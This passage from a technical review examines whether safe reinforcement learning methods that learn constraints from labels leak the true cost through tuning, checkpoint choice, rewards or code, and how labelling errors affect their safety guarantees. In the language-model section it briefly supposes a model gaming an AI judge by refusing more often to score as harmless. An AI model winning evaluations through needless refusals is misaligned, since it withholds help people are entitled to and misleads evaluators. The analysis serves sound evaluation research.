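Choosing among nine configurations by their true cost gives the learner at most $\log_2 9\approx 3.2$ bits of information, very little compared with thousands of labels. But those bits can contain information that the labels lack. The average true cost shows directly whether a learned constraint is too lenient, while an over-budget label doesn't show how far over budget a trajectory went.

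PbCRL has two settings that illustrate the difference between tuning that needs the true cost and tuning that doesn't. One is the weight $\zeta$ on an extra training term,

$$-\zeta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat C)}{H},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat C)$ is the variance of the learned costs in a batch and $H$ is the entropy of the batch's comparison labels. The model can't change $H$, so the term rewards it for spreading out its predictions. Li and colleagues argue that nearly equal costs would give the policy too weak a signal to learn from. They tested four weights on Goal, where the budget is 20.

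| Weight $\zeta$ | Return / cost midway | Return / cost at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.8 / 17.9 | 6.5 / 21.9 |
| 0.001 | 22.9 / 18.4 | 23.4 / 18.5 |
| 0.00001 | 22.5 / 24.5 | 20.6 / 19.2 |
| 0 | 22.1 / 24.8 | 20.7 / 18.4 |

They use a weight of 0.001, which gives the highest return at both points. The learner is allowed to see the reward, so an experimenter could have picked this weight without looking at the true cost.

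The experimenter, however, needs some information about safety to choose the margin $\delta$ well. On the same task, the return was 24.55 with no margin and 23.41 with a margin of 1, so an experimenter choosing by return would use no margin, and the policy would end up 8 over budget. The main results use a margin of 1 as the starting value, and the published comparison of margins uses the true cost. The paper doesn't establish whether the margin was chosen before or after that comparison, so leakage is possible but unconfirmed.

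PbCRL also has a built-in safeguard. It adjusts the margin during policy training using only labels, so the adjustment passes the test. In the experiments, though, starting values from 0 to 2 led to final costs from 28.1 to 16.5 on Goal. The starting value would hardly matter if the adjustment worked perfectly, so either it was switched off in those runs or it couldn't undo a poor starting value.

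The printed formula adjusts $\delta$ by following the gradient of the mismatch between the predicted and labelled shares of unsafe trajectories. The predicted share depends on how many trajectories have a learned cost above zero. A tiny change in $\delta$ almost never changes that number, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The program must use some approximation that the formula omits, and how well the defence works depends on that approximation.

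Chirra and colleagues' reasons for their segment lengths depend on the true cost to different degrees. In Driver, an experimenter could tell from the labels alone that long segments are all unsafe, so the choice of length is harmless. For Goal and Push, they plot true costs along a trajectory to show that the robot touches obstacles only briefly. A person could have learned this by watching the robot, but an experimenter who compared segment lengths by true cost would have had an advantage. The text is consistent with the lengths having been chosen either way.

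They also decided to judge whether a trajectory is new by its states alone, because including the actions worsened performance. If "performance" includes the true cost, the same concern applies. Their tests of a budget offset are harmless as reported, because they present the offset as a separate experiment on one task and acknowledge that it would need tuning.

Label-based rules could replace much of this tuning. An experimenter could shorten the segments whenever nearly all the labels agree, or collect a few hundred step labels and count how many safe steps the learned cost marks as violations. These step labels should count towards the paper's reported total. An experimenter could also take settings from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues gave all four learners the same settings and took the learning rates from earlier work. The earlier work on robots used similar tasks, so those rates may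 reflect some tuning against a true cost, but not tuning to this benchmark's limits.

### Stopping points and seeds

A policy's true cost varies during training, so an experimenter who picks the checkpoint with the lowest cost can make a poor learner look safe. Suppose the budget is 20 and ten checkpoints all have a real average cost of 24. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 3. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about

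$$24-1.54\times 3\approx 19.4,$$

which is within budget. Running the chosen checkpoint for another 100 episodes would expose the error, because the estimate would on average return to 24.

Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes doesn't solve the problem if the checkpoints really differ in safety. The chosen policy would then be as safe as it looks, but the learner had no way to identify it, so in real use training would have stopped at some other checkpoint.

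Choosing among seeds works the same way. On the Button task, SafeQIL's cost over three seeds averaged 70.1 with a standard deviation of 73.0, so the lowest must have been 28 or less. Reporting only the best seed would have cut the published cost by more than half. Papadopoulos and Vouros report the average, so this example only shows what selection could do.

Chirra and colleagues report best seeds only for the methods that are given the true cost, so this choice can't have inflated their learner's results. Liu and colleagues list their seeds for the robots as 123, 321, 456, 654 and 666. The three seeds for driving, where one run takes 10 to 12 hours, come from the same list. Reusing the list across tasks leaves less room to choose seeds by their results, although publishing it doesn't prove that nobody tried others.

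Li and colleagues stop training PbCRL's cost model early to avoid overfitting, but don't say how they decide when to stop. The usual method is to set aside some labels and stop when the model's predictions of them no longer improve. That would be harmless, since the learner already has those labels, but stopping when the learned costs best match the true ones would leak information about the true costs.

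The simplest safeguard is to fix the number of training steps in advance. An experimenter who wants to choose a checkpoint can use labelled trajectories. With 100 per checkpoint, the estimated share of trajectories over budget has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, and ten checkpoints would use 1,000 labels. These labels can't show the average cost, but they would usually be enough to reject a policy that is over budget in most of its episodes.

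### Rewards and endings that signal violations

A learner may behave safely because the reward already punishes unsafe behaviour. In the Driver simulator, Chirra and colleagues give the car a reward of 10 for each unit of progress along the road. The car loses 1 for leaving the road, driving backward or straying from the centre of its lane, and 100 for a collision. Since leaving the road and driving backward also count towards the true cost, the reward discourages two kinds of violation even before the learner receives any labels.

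A collision subtracts as much reward as ten units of progress add. It also ends the episode, so a car that crashes at step 40 of 100 loses the reward from the remaining 60 steps. Both effects encourage the car to keep some distance from other vehicles, which is another part of the true constraint. The navigation tasks have no such signal, since their episodes run for 1,000 steps even if the robot hits something.

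It isn't clear whether these penalties applied to the learner's car. In the paper, the agent trained on reward alone used this reward function. The cost function for the constrained agents "incorporates some of the constraints from the reward function", which could mean that the penalties moved to the cost or that they appear in both. Li and colleagues use the same simulator for their driving tasks and describe a reward based only on progress towards the destination.

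Driver would pass the test for leakage even if the learner kept the penalties, because the reward is a declared input. If the experimenter changed the true constraint to allow driving off the road but kept the reward and labels the same, the learner would return the same policy. However, the overlap between the penalties and the constraint would make the result harder to interpret, since the penalties alone might produce good behaviour on the road.

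Information leaked through the reward penalties can't fully explain RLSF's lower violation rate in this case. The agent trained on reward alone also received the penalties, yet it violated the constraint far more often than RLSF did, so the labels must have contributed. They most likely helped with speed and distance, because the reward doesn't include the speed limit and penalizes closeness only when it ends in a crash.

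Reporting each type of violation separately would show which ones the reward alone prevents. If the reward-only car rarely leaves the road, staying on the road is not evidence that the learner has learned that constraint, and the comparison should use speeding and following distance instead. The experimenter could also remove the overlapping penalties and retrain the learner.

One practical reason to keep them is that a real designer would put every known danger into the reward or a written constraint and use labels only for the rest. An evaluation that does the same tests a realistic combination, provided it credits the learner only with what it had to learn from labels.

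### True cost left in the training code

PPO-Lagrangian uses the cost both to update the multiplier and to train the cost critic, a separate network that predicts future cost so the algorithm can judge individual actions. A programmer who adapts the code for a learned cost has to replace the true cost in both places, and could easily miss one because the same routine can train on either cost. Liu and colleagues, for example, use one PPO-Lagrangian routine to train the expert on the true constraint and three of the learners on learned constraints, changing only the constraint function passed to it.

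Updating the Lagrange multiplier with the true cost would hide errors in the learned cost. Suppose the budget is 25 and the learned cost misses half of all violations. If the program correctly used the learned cost for the update, the policy would settle at a learned cost of 25, which is a true cost of 50. If it used the true cost instead, the multiplier would keep rising until the true cost fell to 25, and the learner would appear to have inferred the constraint correctly.

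An error in the critic is harder to notice. PPO implementations commonly use generalised advantage estimation, which scores an action by adding up terms of the form

$$\hat c_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $\hat c_t$ is the learned cost of a step and $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction of future cost from state $s$. A parameter between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later terms. Suppose the learned cost is zero everywhere, but the critic has trained on the true cost. If an action takes the robot from a state with $V=5$ to one with $V=12$, and $\gamma=0.99$, the term is $0+11.88-5=6.88$. The action looks costly although the learned cost contains nothing. When the parameter is 1, the predictions for the states in between cancel out and this effect largely disappears, so the size of the leak depends on an ordinary training setting.

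PbCRL avoids both errors in the formulas Li and colleagues give, which use the learned cost for the critic's targets and the multiplier's updates. Their results are also indirect evidence that the multiplier used the learned cost. Without the margin, PbCRL finished well over budget on Goal, whereas a multiplier updated with the true cost would have kept rising and pushed the cost down. PPO-BT also settled over budget on Goal, with its learned cost almost exactly at the limit, as expected from a correct implementation whose cost model underestimates the true cost.

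RLSF shows the opposite pattern in these experiments, where its true cost on Goal is far below the budget but its learned cost is far above it. If the multiplier had been updated from the true cost, the penalty would have shrunk to zero and the policy would have pursued more reward. Its return stayed low, so the multiplier was evidently responding to the learned cost. None of these figures rules out an error in a critic, but no such error has been documented.

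A useful check for leaks is to replace the learned cost with zero at every step. The agent should then behave as if it had no constraint. If it still avoids hazards more than an agent trained on reward alone, the true cost is reaching it some other way. The simulator can also send the real cost only to the labelling and grading scripts and return an invalid number to the training code, so that any calculation using that number fails visibly.

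Stored data can also leak information. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded a cost with every step of their human demonstrations, but this is harmless because SafeQIL's formulas don't use those costs. Every demonstration also had zero cost, so the recorded costs add nothing to the learner's existing assumption that the demonstrations are safe.

### Fair uses of the true cost

Whether the learner may use the true cost depends on the application the experiment represents. Chirra and colleagues allow the evaluator to be a person or a system that computes the cost of selected trajectories. Such a system might be accurate but too slow to run at every step. An engineer who has one could use it to choose settings as well as to provide labels, so an experiment that uses the true cost for both would represent that situation fairly.

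Evaluations used to tune settings by true cost should count as feedback. Comparing four settings with five seeds each, at 100 episodes per policy, takes 2,000 trajectories. RLSF needed labels on only about 890 trajectories to learn the circling task with the simple robot. The tuning would more than triple the number of trajectories evaluated, and reporting only the 890 would understate how much feedback the method needs.

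An engineer may also train a policy in simulation and run it elsewhere. The finished policy needs neither the critic nor the multiplier, so both could openly use the simulator's cost during training. But a method that does this has the same access to the cost as PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true constraint, so matching that reference would no longer be evidence that the method learned the constraint from labels.

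One experiment by Li and colleagues has no simulator cost that could leak. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on people's judgements of which responses were more helpful and which were less harmful, and used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. PbCRL had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, the language-model method from which they adapted PPO-BT. For helpfulness, the rates were 80.7% and 79.4%. The advantage in harmlessness can't come from a PPO-Lagrangian agent's trajectories or from a hidden budget. But Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and report no variation between runs. The judge's verdicts could also influence the choice of settings, as a true cost could.

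## What error-free labels leave out

Unlike a labelling script, a person watching an episode can miss a contact that lasts three steps, lose concentration, or judge more strictly in the second week than in the first. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is often noisy while their simulated feedback is not, and Li and colleagues list error-free feedback as one of their method's assumptions. How much human errors matter depends largely on whether they are random or follow a pattern.

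### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Research on learning rewards ran into the same problem earlier. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, kept the script but made it imperfect. Their simulated teacher compares two segments of $H$ steps, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and prefers the first with probability

$$P[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{H-t}r^0_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{H-t}r^0_t\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{H-t}r^1_t\big)},$$

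where $r^0_t$ and $r^1_t$ are the true rewards at step $t$. A large $\beta$ makes the teacher pick the better segment almost every time, and $\beta=0$ makes it toss a coin. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives early steps less weight, like a viewer who mostly remembers the end of a clip.

The teacher discards the pair if both segments earn too little reward and declares a tie if their totals are close. Otherwise, it chooses one segment but reports the other with probability $\varepsilon$. The benchmark changes one of these settings at a time.

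| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | $\beta\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$, $\varepsilon=0$ | always prefers the higher total |
| Random | $\beta=1$ | errs more often when the totals are close |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma=0.9$ | discounts early steps |
| Mistaken | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | reverses one answer in ten |
| Skipping | skip threshold above 0 | discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
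| Tying | tie threshold above 0 | calls similar segments equal |

Lee and colleagues trained two reward-learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms often did poorly with the random and mistaken teachers, which give wrong answers. Teachers that skipped questions or called ties were much less of a problem, and on the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, they were more useful than the error-free teacher.

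The random teacher could be adapted to over-budget labels by having it call a trajectory with cost $C$ unsafe with probability $\sigma(\beta(C-d))$, where $d$ is the budget. With $d=25$ and $\beta=0.1$, it would call a trajectory unsafe 52% of the time at a cost of 26, 88% of the time at 45 and almost always at 95. Most errors would fall near the budget, where they do the least harm. The error rate would also show roughly how far a trajectory is from the budget, which error-free labels don't show. The Bradley–Terry model that Li and colleagues fit to their labels assumes a teacher of this kind.

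A short-sighted teacher gives worse labels. With $\gamma=0.9$, the weights of all steps add up to at most 10, so a teacher with a budget of 25 would accept a robot that spent the whole episode in a hazard. With a budget of 5, twenty steps in a hazard would exceed the budget, with a weighted total of 8.8, but after twenty safe steps the total would fall to 1.1. The label would change from "violated" back to "acceptable", which Low and colleagues assume can't happen.

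Labeling mistakes matter more when violations are rare. Suppose 4% of steps are violations and the teacher reverses 10% of step labels. Of every 1,000 steps, it marks 36 as unsafe correctly and 96 as unsafe wrongly, so almost three quarters of its "unsafe" labels are wrong. Comparisons don't have this problem, because the two answers are about equally common.

If a safety teacher skipped pairs in which both trajectories were clearly unsafe, it would remove the only labels showing that a cost of 900 is worse than a cost of 95, since both are over budget. An evaluator who judges one segment at a time might instead skip unclear cases, such as a contact hidden behind the robot. If most of the skipped cases are violations, the remaining labels will make hidden contacts look safer than they are.

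Ties would be common in safety comparisons because many trajectories have no violations. The error-free teacher's formula always picks the second segment when the totals are equal, so the model learns a difference that doesn't exist. For a single trajectory, an "unsure" answer could work like a tie, indicating that the cost is close to the budget.

### Random errors in over-budget labels

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with an equivalent of the mistaken teacher. They flipped each label with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20%, both in the constraint model's pretraining data and in the labels it received during policy training. Each run had 1,000 labelled trajectories, and the budget was 25. Each entry gives the return, then the cost with its standard deviation in brackets.

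| Task | No errors | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522 / 16.3 (4.7) | 2,607 / 15.9 (7.8) | 2,293 / 24.4 (14.1) | 2,346 / 17.2 (18.9) |
| Hopper | 1,426 / 18.0 (4.7) | 1,344 / 33.9 (20.6) | 1,373 / 27.3 (29.2) | 1,310 / 49.0 (55.2) |
| Ant Run | 494 / 23.0 (4.0) | 469 / 21.0 (4.0) | 364 / 18.8 (8.4) | 310 / 25.8 (15.0) |
| Car Run | 566 / 21.4 (4.8) | 544 / 17.8 (3.1) | 532 / 11.7 (6.7) | 457 / 27.4 (35.7) |

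The paper concludes that with up to 10% of labels wrong, the cost stays near or below the budget and the return declines only slightly. The Hopper results fit this conclusion poorly, since the average cost is already 33.9 with 5% of labels wrong. Ant Run stays within budget with 10% wrong but loses 26% of its return.

Training also becomes unreliable, which the averages don't show. At a 20% error rate, Ant's average cost of 17.2 is within the budget of 25, but the standard deviation across the eight seeds is 18.9, so at least one seed must have exceeded the budget. On Hopper, the standard deviation rises from 4.7 with no errors to 55.2, so the learner's safety depends heavily on the random seed.

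Low and colleagues attribute the lower returns to caution, because noisy labels make the predicted probabilities vary more between trajectories, which makes their constraint stricter. Noisy labels also make the constraint harder to meet by lowering the probabilities of safe trajectories. If 20% of labels are wrong, even a perfectly safe trajectory is labeled acceptable only 80% of the time, so a well-fitted model gives it a probability of 0.8. The constraint requires an average of at least 0.9, which no policy could reach, so the Lagrange multiplier would keep rising. If 10% are wrong, only a policy that never goes over budget could satisfy the constraint.

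Someone who knew the error rate could correct for this. At 20%, a policy with 90% of its trajectories truly acceptable would have

$$0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.2=74\%$$

of them labelled acceptable, so the requirement should be 0.74. With a human labeller, the error rate would have to be measured first.

When 20% of the labels are wrong, the average cost is higher than with error-free labels on all four tasks, so caution can't be the whole explanation. The wrong labels probably also lead the model to assign cost to the wrong behaviour.

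This test may be easier than learning from a person who makes the same share of errors. Low and colleagues describe the errors as affecting each partial trajectory, which suggests that the errors were drawn separately for each checkpoint. A trajectory that goes over budget halfway through a 1,000-step episode has 25 later labels that should all be "violated". If each has a separate 20% chance of being wrong, about 20 of them will still be correct on average. A person who missed the violation would probably keep labeling the trajectory acceptable at every later checkpoint.

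The test also leaves out changes in the evaluator's standard. Low and colleagues say drifting labels may need additional methods. TraCeS stayed within a budget of 50 on all four tasks, but the budget was fixed throughout each run. If an operator tightened it halfway through training, some older stored labels would contradict the newer ones.

### Does RLSF's safety guarantee survive wrong labels?

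RLSF guarantees that a policy safe under the learned cost is also safe under the true cost, assuming that segments labelled safe never contain violations. A single wrong label breaks that assumption, but the guarantee can still hold.

Suppose the evaluator gives each segment the wrong label with probability $e$, independently of what the segment contains. Take one state and action, and let $q$ be the share of its segments that are truly unsafe. With unlimited data, RLSF's estimate that the pair is safe becomes the share of its segments labelled safe,

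$$p=(1-q)(1-e)+qe,$$

which can be rearranged as

$$p-\tfrac12=\tfrac12\,(1-2q)(1-2e).$$

RLSF assigns a cost of 1 when $p$ is below one half. If $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so $p$ falls on the same side of one half as it would without errors. An unsafe pair has $q=1$, which gives $p=e$, so RLSF still assigns it a cost of 1. Random errors therefore don't change the learned costs in the limit, and the guarantee holds.

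With limited data, label errors can change the learned cost. If 20% of labels are wrong and an unsafe pair has appeared in five segments, there is a 6% chance that at least three of them are labelled safe, making the learned cost 0. With twenty segments, the chance of a wrong result is 0.3%. RLSF's sampling rule makes it more likely that a pair has few labels, because it requests labels only for trajectories with enough unfamiliar states. A state that was mislabelled early gets another label only if it appears in a trajectory with enough other states that are unfamiliar.

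The guarantee fails if people consistently overlook one kind of violation. Suppose they miss 80% of brief contacts with a vase, and a state involving such a contact appears only in segments with no other violation. Those segments are all unsafe, but 80% of them are labelled safe, so the estimate $p$ is 0.8 and the learned cost is 0. More data doesn't correct the error, because the estimate converges to 0.8.

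The proof can be adapted to show the size of the damage. Write $F$ for the expected number of safe steps that the learned cost counts as violations, and $M$ for the expected number of violations that it misses. For any policy,

$$\text{true cost}=\text{learned cost}-F+M .$$

In the original proof, $M$ is zero, so the true cost can't exceed the learned cost. With $F=5$ and $M=30$, a policy that meets a budget of 40 under the learned cost can have a true cost as high as 65. If driving through vases is a shortcut, training will also increase $M$.

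An overall error rate doesn't show whether this will happen. Suppose 90% of violations are steps inside hazards, which people miss 2% of the time, and the other 10% are brief contacts, which they miss 80% of the time. Overall, they miss 9.8% of violations, about the same rate as B-Pref's mistaken teacher. With enough data, RLSF could learn from B-Pref's teacher, but from these people's labels it would learn that brief contacts are allowed.

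Longer segments can hide the problem for a while. If 60% of the segments with a vase contact also contain a hazard violation that people notice, only $0.4\times0.8=32\%$ of them are labelled safe, and RLSF classifies the contact as unsafe. As the policy learns to avoid hazards, fewer segments contain such a violation, so the share labelled safe rises towards 80%. Once the newer segments outnumber the older ones, the learned cost of a vase contact can drop to 0.

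Human labelers are probably most likely to miss brief contacts, like those in Chirra and colleagues' Goal and Push tasks, so the published results on these tasks depend more on error-free labels than the results on Circle do, where a robot outside the walls is easy to see. False alarms are less dangerous because they can only raise the learned cost. A person who objected to every harmless vase contact would make the robot too cautious, but the guarantee would still hold.

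### People who label or interrupt

Low and colleagues ran a small study in which a human annotator labelled whether a simulated runner fell. The policy trained only on the learned safety signal, without the task reward. Each method ran with three seeds, and the annotator then judged ten new trajectories per seed without knowing which method had produced them. The runner stayed upright in 20 of 30 trajectories with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF, and 10 with the simpler model that learns a step cost and a budget.

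The difference between TraCeS and RLSF is about as large as chance could produce with so few trajectories. These figures also don't measure how well the methods cope with human error, because the study reports no error rate for the annotator. A fall is much easier to see than a brief contact. A human also judged the final trajectories, so a consistent mistake could have affected both the labels and the grades. For example, if the annotator had missed slow falls during both training and grading, a robot that fell slowly would have counted as a success.

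A simulator lets evaluators measure such errors directly. A script could detect a fall from the robot's orientation, and evaluators could compare the result with the annotator's label. In a navigation task, they could ask several people to label the same few hundred segments, then record how often they miss each kind of violation and how the miss rate changes with the length of the contact. With 100 brief contacts, the estimated miss rate would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. A script that made errors at the measured rates would be a more realistic test than one that reversed labels at random.

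People can also interrupt the agent instead of labelling its behaviour afterwards. Chirra and colleagues cite two examples. In *Learning constraints from human stop-feedback in reinforcement learning* (2023), by Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, the evaluator ends the episode when the agent is about to do something unsafe. In *Trial without error* (2017), by Saunders and colleagues, the person takes control and guides the agent to a safe state.

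Unlike a label for a whole episode, an interruption shows when the danger arose, although reaction time can delay the interruption. At 20 steps per second, a half-second delay makes the stop ten steps late. A successful interruption also prevents the expected violation, so the recorded trajectory can't show whether stopping was necessary. In a simulator, the experimenter can save the state at the interruption and let the agent continue in a copy. If no violation follows, the interruption was probably a false alarm.

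### Language models have no true cost to check against

No simulator can compute how harmful a language model's answer is, so Li and colleagues used other models to grade the answers in their language-model experiment. They report the judge's win rates and scores from learned reward and cost models. A lower cost score means less harmful answers.

| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Learned reward | Learned cost |
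|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

Both measures of harm rank the four methods in the same order, but they differ on the size of PbCRL's advantage. PbCRL's lead over Safe RLHF is about a third as large as Safe RLHF's lead over PPO when measured by the judge, but only about a fortieth as large when measured by the learned cost. In the robot tasks, the simulator's cost could resolve such a difference. The language-model results also have no counterpart to PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost, so the remaining room for improvement is unknown.

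The learned cost is a weaker check when the same cost model was used to train the policy. Training would favour answers that the model wrongly scores as harmless, and the evaluation would repeat those errors. A separate judge reduces this risk, though its own errors still affect the result.

Random errors by the judge would make the methods look more alike. If the judge picked the wrong answer 10% of the time, a true win rate $w$ would appear as $0.1+0.8w$. The reported harmlessness rates of 82.1% and 76.5% would then correspond to true rates of about 90% and 83%, with PbCRL still ahead. A consistent bias, however, could reverse the ranking. For example, if the judge treated every refusal as harmless, a model could win by refusing more often. PbCRL's slightly higher helpfulness rate than Safe RLHF's is some evidence against this, because refusals usually make a model less helpful.

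Without a true cost, evaluators often compare several people's labels for the same answers. Two people who each make independent errors on 10% of yes-or-no labels will agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of them, so evaluators can estimate the random error rate from the agreement rate. Agreement can't reveal a kind of harm that both people overlook, because they give those answers the same label.
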